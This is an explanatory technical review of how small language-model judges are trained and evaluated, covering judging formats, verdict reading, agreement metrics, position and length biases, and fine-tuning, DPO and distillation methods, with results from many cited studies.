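# Training small language models as judges: methods, supervision, cost and inherited bias

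## What a small judge does and what its training must supply

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. Developers use judges to compare systems, filter training data, reward a model while it trains, and pick out answers that a person should check before release. They commonly use a large commercial model with a suitable prompt. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists the drawbacks: every judgment adds to the cost, answers come back slowly, the data leaves the developer's network, and the provider can change the model without notice. A small judge is a language model of under about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that does the same job, often on a single graphics processor. Models of this size usually judge less reliably than the best large ones, so researchers train them for the task, which requires examples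 with verdicts attached.

### One question in three formats

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a 50-euro coat, then 10% off the reduced price, and someone asks two models what the coat now costs. Response A reads: "The two discounts come to 30% in total. Thirty per cent of 50 euros is 15 euros, so the coat now costs 35 euros." Response B, which is correct, reads: "36 euros. The first discount brings it down to 40, and the second takes off 4."

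In pairwise judging, the judge sees the question with both responses and picks the better one, which here is B. In pointwise judging, it sees a single response and grades it, perhaps 2 out of 5 for A and 5 out of 5 for B, or "incorrect" and "correct". With a full rubric, the judge checks the response against many narrower criteria and returns a verdict on each. One criterion might be whether the response takes the second discount off the reduced price, which B does and A does not.

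A pairwise verdict needs no agreed scale, but it does not show whether either response is good. If B had answered 34 euros, the judge would still have had to choose one. Pointwise scores let a developer rank hundreds of responses without comparing every pair, provided that a 4 means the same thing each time. Criterion verdicts are the easiest for a person to check, but they cover only the criteria someone wrote down.

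In any format, the prompt may include a reference answer. If the reference answer is "36 euros", the judge has little to do beyond comparing two numbers, but without it the judge must work out the price itself. Much of the disagreement between published results on small judges is due to this difference.

### Reading the verdict

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network turns every token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A developer can take the verdict from the finished text, from the probabilities or from the hidden states.

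Text is the simplest output to use, because a short program can search it for a phrase such as "the better response is B". Laddha and colleagues limited their judges to either 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or 8,192, enough for a reasoning trace. Neither limit was always better. Of the 13 judges that could work both ways, eight did better on mathematics with the short limit, and eight did better on general reasoning with the long one. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, went from 71% with the short limit to 95% with the long one on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

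Token probabilities give a graded score instead of a bare verdict. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, ask a model whether a solution is correct and compute

p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO))

where q(YES) is the total probability of all the tokens that express a yes, and q(NO) the total for a no. If the totals are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75; the remaining 0.2, spread over other tokens, drops out. A developer can rank answers by this score and send the lowest to a reviewer. The reading costs one pass through the model, with no text to generate.

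The formula returns a number even when the model was not about to give a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five judges of 8 billion parameters or fewer to reply with exactly one character, then checked which token each model ranked highest. On JudgeBench, a set of hard technical comparisons, Qwen3-8B ranked a verdict token highest in both response orders on only 51% of pairs under one choice of answer letters. The researchers pooled 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge did not do this and read a forced verdict from the verdict tokens anyway. When the two responses swapped places, the forced verdict reversed on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the same judges wrote out an answer. In nearly every reversal, the forced verdict favored whichever response came first. Accuracy was about the same with both methods because the judges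 were close to guessing on these pairs. Reading first tokens therefore loses little when only the verdicts matter, but it inflates measurements of a judge's sensitivity to order.

Even if the judge reasons first, the probability of its verdict token carries little information about how close the decision was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the token merely repeats a choice already made in the written argument.

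To use hidden states, a developer records them as the model processes the judging prompt, then trains a probe, a small classifier that maps them to a verdict. The model's own weights stay fixed. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, average a layer's hidden states over the whole prompt, or take only the last token's, and fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability). Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found that probes can recover human preferences that the same judges' verdicts miss. The probes had a large advantage on some pairwise benchmarks but none on two rubric-scoring tasks.

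### Measures of a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, which are the verdicts an experiment treats as correct, whoever supplied them. It can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90 of 100 criterion checks should come out "met" and 10 "failed", a judge that always answers "met" is 90% accurate but catches none of the failures.

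Macro-F1 exposes this. For each possible verdict,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the cases in which the judge correctly gave that verdict, FP those in which it gave the verdict wrongly, and FN those in which it should have given the verdict and did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the verdicts, so a rare one weighs as much as a common one. The judge that always answers "met" gets 0.95 for "met", zero for "failed", and a macro-F1 of 0.47. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, uses the measure to compare judges' rubric verdicts with human labels. It computes the figure separately for each of 12 reports and then averages.

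Krippendorff's alpha measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected)

Here D(observed) is the disagreement among the raters, and D(expected) is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If raters disagree a fifth as often as chance predicts, alpha is 0.8. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and for ordered scores it can treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, three open-weight judges reached an alpha of 0.898 on relevancy and 0.853 on faithfulness, above the study's threshold of 0.80. Alpha measures only agreement, so three judges that always chose the longer response would have an alpha of 1 even if they were all wrong.

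Position-consistent accuracy applies to pairwise judging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines it under the name consistent accuracy: the judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and earns credit only if it identifies the better response both times. In symbols,

Acc = (1/|P|) Σ 1[V(x) = V\*(x) and V(x′) = V\*(x′)]

where P is the set of test pairs, x a pair in one order and x′ the same pair reversed, V the judge's verdict and V\* the reference label. The bracket counts 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure instead of 50%, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. A position-consistent figure of 60% can therefore describe a better judge than a plain accuracy of 65%.

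### Position, length and self-preference bias

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) briefly defines the biases that recur throughout this literature. Position bias is a preference based on where a response appears, as when the judge picks whichever of the 35-euro and 36-euro answers comes first. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference based on length, as when the judge prefers the 35-euro answer because its explanation is longer. A judge shows self-preference bias when it favours its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Qwen3-8B would show it by repeatedly choosing its own answers over equally good ones from Llama-3.1-8B. Training can add a related bias, teacher preference bias, in which a judge favours the outputs of the larger model that supplied its labels.

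Position bias varies considerably between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily happen by chance. Running the judge again with the order swapped is enough to detect the bias, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) did this for 21 judges.

Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer response is sometimes better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures it on comparisons that human annotators called a tie. When the judge picked a winner in these comparisons, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

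### Small judges without training

Untrained small judges look rather good in the broadest test of them. Laddha and colleagues ran 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on ten benchmarks. On eight of these, each model judged whether solutions were correct, making 64,824 judgments in each setting. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 was the most accurate at 89.55%, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini reached 88.22%.

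Those judges, however, had the reference answer in the prompt. Most of the solutions to the easier problems were also correct. The two models that wrote them solved 95% and 82% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so a judge that approved every solution would have scored about 89% on it. The best judges scored more than 98%. Some models were also less accurate outside mathematics. When giving quick verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.9% on mathematical solutions and 58.7% on general reasoning.

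The ranking changed when the same models graded quality from 1 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations, Phi-4 dropped to ninth place, with a rank correlation of about 0.21 between its scores and the reference scores (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Phi-4-Reasoning, a related model trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. The MT-Bench reference scores came from two large models, so this ranking measures agreement with those models, not with people. On SummEval, where human experts had scored the summaries, Phi-4 was again the best of the 16, at 0.52. Still, a judge that checks answers well may be mediocre at grading quality, and even the top correlations on both benchmarks are moderate.

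The weakness of small judges is much plainer when they have no reference answer. In *JudgeBoard*, Bi, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer competition problems from the MATH dataset, selected about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and asked judges to tell them apart unaided.

| Subject | Best small judge (up to 14B) | Best large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 67.4% | 77.9% |
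| Number theory | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Counting and probability | 76.1% | 88.9% |

Because half the answers were wrong, a judge could score 50% by approving all of them, and several small judges approved nearly all. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.1% overall on algebra but caught only 5.4% of the wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B, one of the two best small judges in that subject, caught 36.6%, and the best large judge caught 57.0%. A model trained with such judges' scores as its reward would receive full reward for many of its mistakes. Size is not the only factor, since the newer Gemma 3 4B beat the older Llama 3 70B in all three subjects.

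Methods for improving a small judge without training it have had mixed results. Bi and colleagues had copies of one model debate under different reasoning instructions and then take a majority vote. With debate, Qwen3-14B matched the best large judge on algebra and beat it in the other two subjects, but Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on number theory fell from 79.2% to 72.3%. Laddha and colleagues tried another debate procedure, with reference answers in the prompt, and every debate did worse than its strongest member alone. Both procedures require several model calls per verdict, which offsets some of the advantage of using a small judge.

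The smallest models can favour a response because of its position rather than its content. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, with each pair shown in both orders. They left Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B out of their main agreement analyses because both models chose the response in position B about 80% of the time. One of the two chose the same response in both orders in 16.5% of comparisons and the other in 10.6%, while the remaining 19 judges ranged from 27.4% to 64.0%.

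The same study shows that training can improve a small judge. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B matched the reference labels on 66.7% of 11,765 test pairs when picking the better response overall, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, matched them on 72.7%. Fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter model on all 35,156 training pairs raised its agreement to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on only 256 labelled pairs from each of the 17 source datasets did not help (66.4%). Learning only how much weight to give each of the 87 attributes, with the model unchanged, reached 70.8% with the same number of labelled pairs, but this method requires a judgment on every attribute. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so these gains may not carry over to unfamiliar material.

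### Training methods and label sources

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights so that it reproduces target outputs. In distillation, the targets come from a teacher, a larger model whose verdicts, critiques or token probabilities the small judge learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and an automatic check rewards the attempt if the verdict matches a stored label. Training a probe changes only the small classifier that reads the model's hidden states.

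Of these descriptions, only that of distillation specifies who decided that B was the better answer to the coat question. The verdict could have come from a human annotator, a teacher, an answer key containing "36 euros", or the way someone constructed the pair, for example by inserting the error into a correct solution to produce A. Cao and colleagues mixed such sources by combining 17 existing datasets. Nine contain human preferences, two contain preferences from AI models, and six contain labels supplied by a benchmark.

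| Method | What training changes | What one training example contains | Who or what can supply the label | Does it need a teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human or constructed labels | The judge's weights, or a small set of added weights | A judging prompt and the target verdict, sometimes with a written explanation | Annotators, an answer key, or the construction of the pair | No |
| Distillation | The judge's weights, or a small set of added weights | A judging prompt and the teacher's verdict, critique or token probabilities | The teacher | Yes, by definition |
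| RLVR | The judge's weights, or a small set of added weights | A judging prompt and a stored verdict; the judge writes the reasoning itself | Annotators, an answer key, construction, or a teacher | No, but a teacher may have supplied the stored verdicts |
| Probe on a frozen model | A small classifier only | The hidden states from one judging prompt, and a verdict or score | Annotators, an answer key, construction, or a teacher | No, but the labels often come from one |

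When the training target is text, such as a sentence of critique followed by "B", SFT and distillation use the same computation and differ only in whether a person or a larger model wrote the target. Distillation becomes a different procedure when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, such as 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A, which a single written verdict does not contain.

In RLVR, "verifiable" means only that a model's output can be checked against a stored answer. The check compares a mathematics model's answer with a known solution, and a judge's verdict with the label on file. *J4R* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge this way, with reinforcement learning. The comparison is exact and automatic, but the label may be a matter of opinion or plainly mistaken. If an annotator preferred the 35-euro answer, A, for its fuller explanation, the check rewards "A" every time,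 and the judge learns to prefer A. RLVR removes the need to write example reasoning traces, but it still needs a verdict for every training example, and it passes on any errors in those verdicts to the judge.

Probes also need supervision, even though they leave the model unchanged. A probe learns from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states mean "better". Gulati and Wunder labelled their examples by comparing each solution's final answer with an answer key. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human preferences, and gave probes and fine-tuned versions of the same judges equal numbers of labels so that label count could not explain a difference in results. Li and colleagues used ratings from 1 to 5 from a large model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated them as correct. Their probe learns to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings from a small model's hidden states, so a high test score means that it predicts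 those ratings well.

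## Fine-tuning on human labels and constructed comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on judging prompts paired with target outputs. For the coat question, the target is "B", with or without an explanation. If the explanation comes before the verdict, the judge has to write one every time it judges. The developer can avoid this by putting the explanation after the verdict and stopping generation once the verdict appears, so that the explanation is needed only in training.

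The model reads the prompt and gives each token of the target a probability. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. If the target is the single token "B" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. The training program works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of examples. One pass through the whole file is an epoch.

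The loss is summed only over the target tokens. If the sum included the prompt, the model would also learn to write questions and flawed answers such as A. A long explanation still makes up most of the loss. If the explanation has 100 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes one of the 101 terms in the sum.

### Full and low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

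W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here the matrix B has r columns and the matrix A has r rows. The rank r is a small number such as 16, and α scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while A and B at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. After training, the developer can add the correction into W, so the finished judge runs no slower than the original model.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Comparisons of the two methods can therefore mislead. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label users' prompts safe or unsafe. This task is narrower than judging responses but uses the same kind of training. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage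 points at conventional learning rates, but the gap closed when the researchers used the same search to choose each method's learning rate. They ran that search only on an encoder, a model that classifies text but does not generate it, so the result may not hold for a judge that writes its verdicts.

The training target mattered more. Training the LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict added 4.0 points, even though the model had already produced the verdict by then. Training it to write a sentence of the same length with no content added nothing, so the gain did not come simply from training on more tokens.

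### Choosing a checkpoint

A judge that trains for too long starts to memorise its training examples. Developers therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They score each checkpoint on labelled examples kept out of training and keep the best one. They need a third set of labelled examples for the final test, because the chosen checkpoint has an advantage on the examples used to select it.

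The training, validation and test sets should not share prompts. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in their public dataset repeated a prompt from the training rows, and 34 of those had a different label than in training. They removed the repeats before scoring.

Performance on held-out labels from the same source is also weak evidence of how a judge will perform on unfamiliar material. On the original dataset, every model Alderete and colleagues trained beat an 8-billion-parameter model they had only prompted. On prompts written to slip past safety filters, the trained models trailed it by 8 to 23 points. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%.

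### Training and reading a numerical score

Cross-entropy suits a choice between A and B better than a grade, because it doesn't measure how far a wrong score is from the correct one. If the correct score is 1, a judge that puts most of its probability on 5 incurs the same loss as one that puts it on 2, provided that both give 1 the same probability. Reading only the most probable digit also loses information, since a judge that splits its probability between 7 and 8 can give the same score as one that puts nearly all of it on 7.

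An expected score uses the whole distribution:

ŷ = Σ k · p(k)

where k runs over the possible scores and p(k) is the probability of that digit's token. If a judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Training can then minimise the squared error (y − ŷ)², where y is the labelled score, so that a miss by four points costs far more than a miss by one.

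In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) measured how much each change contributes, using Mistral-7B and about 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4. Their judges write out their reasoning and then give a score from 1 to 5. With cross-entropy training and the score taken from the text, the average correlation with the reference scores on four test sets was 0.521. Using the expected score instead raised it to 0.617, and adding the squared error to the training loss raised it to 0.650. Most of the gain therefore came from using the expected score, which takes almost no extra computation. Training still matters, because the untrained model's expected scores, without written reasoning, reached a correlation of only 0.247.

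Squared error has a weakness of its own. A judge that puts half its probability on 5 and half on 9 has an expected score of exactly 7, and so no loss on an example labelled 7, although it gives 7 itself no probability at all. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), a post about a model that rates philosophical criticism, avoids this by spreading each label over the neighbouring digits in a bell curve:

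q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2σ²)

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

The sum runs over the digits 0 to 9, and σ sets the width of the curve. With σ = 1 and a label of 7, the target is about 0.40 on 7, 0.24 each on 6 and 8, and 0.05 each on 5 and 9. The curve also allows for the expert's uncertainty, since an expert who answered 7 might well have answered 6 on another day.

### What a few hundred expert ratings can do

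The model in that post, Qwen 3.6-27B, is larger than a small judge, but the experiment shows what scarce expert labels can achieve. The labels come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which contains 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety and similar subjects. Questions on these subjects have no answer key, so the researchers rated how good each critique was instead of judging who was right. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes, and at that pace one expert would need between 80 and 240 hours to rate the whole dataset. Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and other raters covered smaller shares.

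The judge learned, through a rank-16 LoRA adapter, to give a single digit without written reasoning. The test measure is a weighted ranking error. For every two critiques of the same argument, the penalty is zero if the judge ranks them as the expert did, and otherwise the difference between the expert's two ratings. Training lowered the error on all five data splits and closed about half the gap to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Those runs lasted three epochs, which was too few. On one split, the error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three epochs on 343 critiques, and 0.053 after twelve epochs on only 262, with the rest set aside for validation.

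Much of the improvement came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. Of 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained model scored 29% at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none that high. This improvement could partly reflect style. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising who wrote each critique. The trained judge kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so it wasn't relying on exact phrasing, but it could still have relied on cues that survive a paraphrase.

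Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service's website and had seven small models answer each, which gave 679 responses. Human experts scored every response twice on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness, from −2 to 2. This produced 8,148 scores, but they cover only 97 distinct questions. The researchers stored the model's frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16 and trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter. They also enlarged the training data by rewording the instructions, reordering the parts of the prompt and randomly masking inessential words.

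| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned with enlarged data | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned without it | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.196 |

The top figure is probably too high. Wang and Lee enlarged the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so altered copies of the same response could end up in both. The version trained without the extra copies avoids that problem and still agreed with the annotators better than any GPT model did. Even that comparison favours the trained judge in one respect, because alpha is lower when a judge consistently scores a point too high. Fine-tuning teaches the judge what the annotators mean by a 1 or a 2, which a prompted model has to infer from the rubric. The paper does not report how well the two sets of human scores agreed,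 so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

Human labels contain mistakes, and accuracy can hide the harm they do. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels on reward models, which are judges that output only a score. Before training, the "better" and "worse" labels were swapped on a growing share of human preference pairs. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the gap between the scores of better and worse responses in an 86-million-parameter model, while halving it in a 2-billion-parameter model required swapping 33%. Accuracy did not fall in proportion to that gap. When half the labels were swapped, they carried no information, and the judge relied more on response length. The correlation between a response's score and its length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels.

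### Labels that come from construction

A developer can avoid annotation by producing pairs in which one response should be worse. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, set out an early and influential version of this method at Meta:

1. A model answers an instruction in the usual way.
2. The model writes a similar but different instruction and answers that one well.
3. The pair goes to the judge under the original instruction, in random order, with the first answer labelled as better.
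4. The judge writes 15 explanations with verdicts. The researchers keep one whose verdict matches the label, or drop the pair if none does.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the kept explanations and repeat the last two steps with the improved judge.

For the coat question, the altered instruction might mention only the first discount. "The coat costs 40 euros" would then be a correct answer to the altered question but a wrong answer to the original, and it reads as fluently as a correct one. The judge trained using altered instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, compared with 80.7% when a model was simply asked for a bad answer.

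After five rounds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same procedure with human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0%. Gains were smaller on other tests, with position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2 pairs rising from 56.5% to 60.6% and agreement with people on MT-Bench from 77.8% to 78.9%. The researchers tested the method only on a 70-billion-parameter model, and it needs a starting model that can already judge reasonably well.

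The method also assumes that the first answer is better. Suppose the model answers the coat question with 35 euros when the correct price is 36, and the altered instruction asks how much the customer saves. The response "You save 14 euros, because the price drops from 50 to 36" answers the original question better, but it is labelled as worse. Keeping only the judge's verdicts that match the label gives little protection against such errors. If the judge rejects a wrong label nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts agrees with it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, and a persuasive argument for the wrong answer then enters the training set. The same filter removes correctly labelled pairs that the judge never gets right, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

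The way training examples are constructed can reveal the answer even when every label is correct. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a severe case in a benchmark for judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where it went wrong. The failures had been produced by inserting an error at a chosen step. In 310 of 311 runs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after that step because of how the run was resumed. Small judges fine-tuned on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and left the error in place, the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the 8-billion-parameter judges lost 31 and 36. The same 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning lost 4.5.

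Constructed errors can also differ from the mistakes that models make unprompted. On a second benchmark, a simple classifier that looked only at the words of the current step located 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the difference arises because the inserted and natural errors mostly came from different tasks. Within one type of task, the classifier's gap shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and the sample was too small to show whether a gap remained.

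### Pairs that differ in one respect

Later work has applied constructed pairs to smaller models, including J1, a family of judges trained by reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter judge that evaluates one response at a time. Labelled responses to different questions differ in topic, length and style as well as quality, so a model has difficulty learning which difference determined the label. The paper's method, CPA, gives each labelled response a counterpart that answers the same question but deserves the opposite verdict. In one example, a response that tells the user how to pickpocket a stranger fails a safety criterion, while its counterpart declines and offers advice on protecting one's belongings.

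A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the counterpart. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if both verdicts match the intended labels. This check is stricter than that of Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, who relied on the judge being trained and needed only one agreement in 15. It also makes the labels depend on large models. The judge, Qwen3-8B with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, then trains on single responses and pairs together, writing a short rationale before each verdict.

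| Criterion | Training examples, single responses | Training examples, CPA | Macro-F1, untrained | Macro-F1, single responses | Macro-F1, CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 900 | 1,790 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 1,232 | 2,398 | 67.5 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Safe response | 1,400 | 2,684 | 76.4 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| No hallucination | 792 | 1,538 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
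| Correct tool parameters | 1,392 | 2,612 | 71.6 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 1,156 | 2,134 | 78.5 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Average | | | 74.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

Each labelled response supplies two training examples with different rationales, so the single-response judges needed only 396 to 700 labels per criterion. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels raised the average score by 13.4 points, and adding the pairs raised it by another 2.5. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best prompted commercial model, averaged 78.6, which was 9.3 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning alone. Gemini still beat the CPA judge on tool parameters, 92.0 to 89.9.

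Training on the pairs alone was almost useless (75.9), because pairwise verdicts set no pass mark. Nor did it help to train one model on single responses and another on pairs and then average their weights, a method known as merging, which reached 86.6. Zangooei and colleagues explain why with an approximation that is easiest to see for a single weight. Let a be the value that suits single responses best and b the value that suits pairs best, and let hₐ and h_b measure how steeply each loss rises around its best value. If a share w of the training data consists of single responses, joint training settles at

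θ = (w·hₐ·a + (1 − w)·h_b·b) / (w·hₐ + (1 − w)·h_b)

Where the pairs hold no information about a weight, h_b is near zero and joint training leaves θ at a, while merging still moves the weight a fixed fraction of the way towards b. Joint training should therefore do better when the pairs are informative about the criterion and neutral about everything else, as CPA's pairs are meant to be. The results fit this account, but the researchers did not measure the steepness of either loss.

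The 2.5-point gain is less certain than it appears in the table. The CPA judges saw nearly twice as many examples over the same number of epochs, and no comparison trained the single-response judges for equally long. Each judge comes from one training run, so the reported spread includes variation between repeated tests but not between training runs. For the "correct answer" criterion, the same question could also appear in the training set with one answer and in the test set with another.

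### Learning from good and bad critiques

Supervised fine-tuning shows a judge only what it should write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it what to avoid. Each training example holds a prompt x, a chosen output c and a rejected output r. For the coat question, c might point out that the second discount applies to 40 euros and end with "B", while r praises the fuller explanation and ends with "A". The loss is

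L = −log σ( β [ log p(c|x)/p₀(c|x) − log p(r|x)/p₀(r|x) ] )

where p is the judge in training, p₀ a frozen copy from before training, β a constant, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as c becomes more probable relative to r. Because only the difference counts, it can also fall while both outputs become less probable. A common remedy is to add the ordinary cross-entropy loss on c.

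*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with this combined loss. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering pairwise choices, numerical scores and yes-or-no classifications. The datasets included the correct verdicts. For each correct verdict, the developers chose a wrong one, such as a 4 or 5 where the correct score was 2, and had a model write a critique supporting each of the two. The judge learned to produce both a critique and a verdict from 70% of the training examples, and only a verdict from the rest.

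The developers scored the four largest datasets with an existing reward model and removed examples below a threshold. They also looked for critiques that contradicted their own verdict, found them in 0.8% of the chosen outputs and 23.7% of the rejected ones, and removed the faulty chosen ones. To decide which datasets to keep, they trained on each separately and tested the result. They also compared filtered selections with random ones of equal size. Filtering improved some datasets a great deal and others very little, so they set each threshold by experiment.

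Selene Mini averaged 0.756 over the three kinds of task on 11 benchmarks, compared with 0.660 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.0% to 89.1%. It also improved on expert-labelled data outside its training sets, from 64% to 74% on medical conversations and from 66.4% to 71.7% on questions about company finances. But its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on a benchmark of long answers to open questions. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from DPO and how much from the half a million filtered examples, because the developers' ablations concern the choice of data and none trains the same model on the same examples without the rejected critiques.

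## Distilling a larger judge's verdicts and critiques

A model wrote the critiques in Selene Mini's training data, but the verdicts came with the datasets. In distillation, a larger teacher model also supplies the verdicts, which are used as the reference labels. The developer therefore needs access to the teacher but doesn't need annotators or an answer key.

### From prompts to a trained student

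An early large-scale example comes from Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Gather prompts. They sampled 105,000 instructions from public collections.
2. Gather varied responses. Eleven open-weight models answered the instructions. The researchers added a reference answer to each set and drew two answers at random.
3. Have the teacher judge them. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained its scores, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without it. The researchers spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments, or 4 cents each.
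4. Check the labels. The researchers reviewed and corrected the 5,000 judgments they had set aside for validation.
5. Train the student. They fine-tuned Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on the other 100,000 judgments, with the cross-entropy loss described earlier.

Randomly pairing answers from eleven models makes it less useful for the student to recognise which model wrote each answer. If one strong model and one weak model had written all the answers, the student could have scored well by telling the two apart.

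Training also included pairs with the two answers and their scores swapped, so that an answer's position carried no information about its score. With 3,500 training examples, this raised the share of pairs on which the 7-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. The researchers withheld the reference answer from some examples, because a judge trained only with or only without reference answers did worse in the other format. The judge trained without them agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs when it had no reference answer, but 73.1% when it received one.

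A stricter check compares the teacher's labels with those of a second large model. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) uses this check for a narrower labelling task, detecting malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents. A 120-billion-parameter model from a different family relabels every record without access to the teacher's label. The 0.5-billion-parameter student trains only on records where the two labels match.

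If two models each mislabel 10% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases, and only 1.2% of those labels are wrong. Real models share many of their mistakes, so keeping only the cases where they agree removes fewer errors than this, and the discarded cases are often the hard ones.

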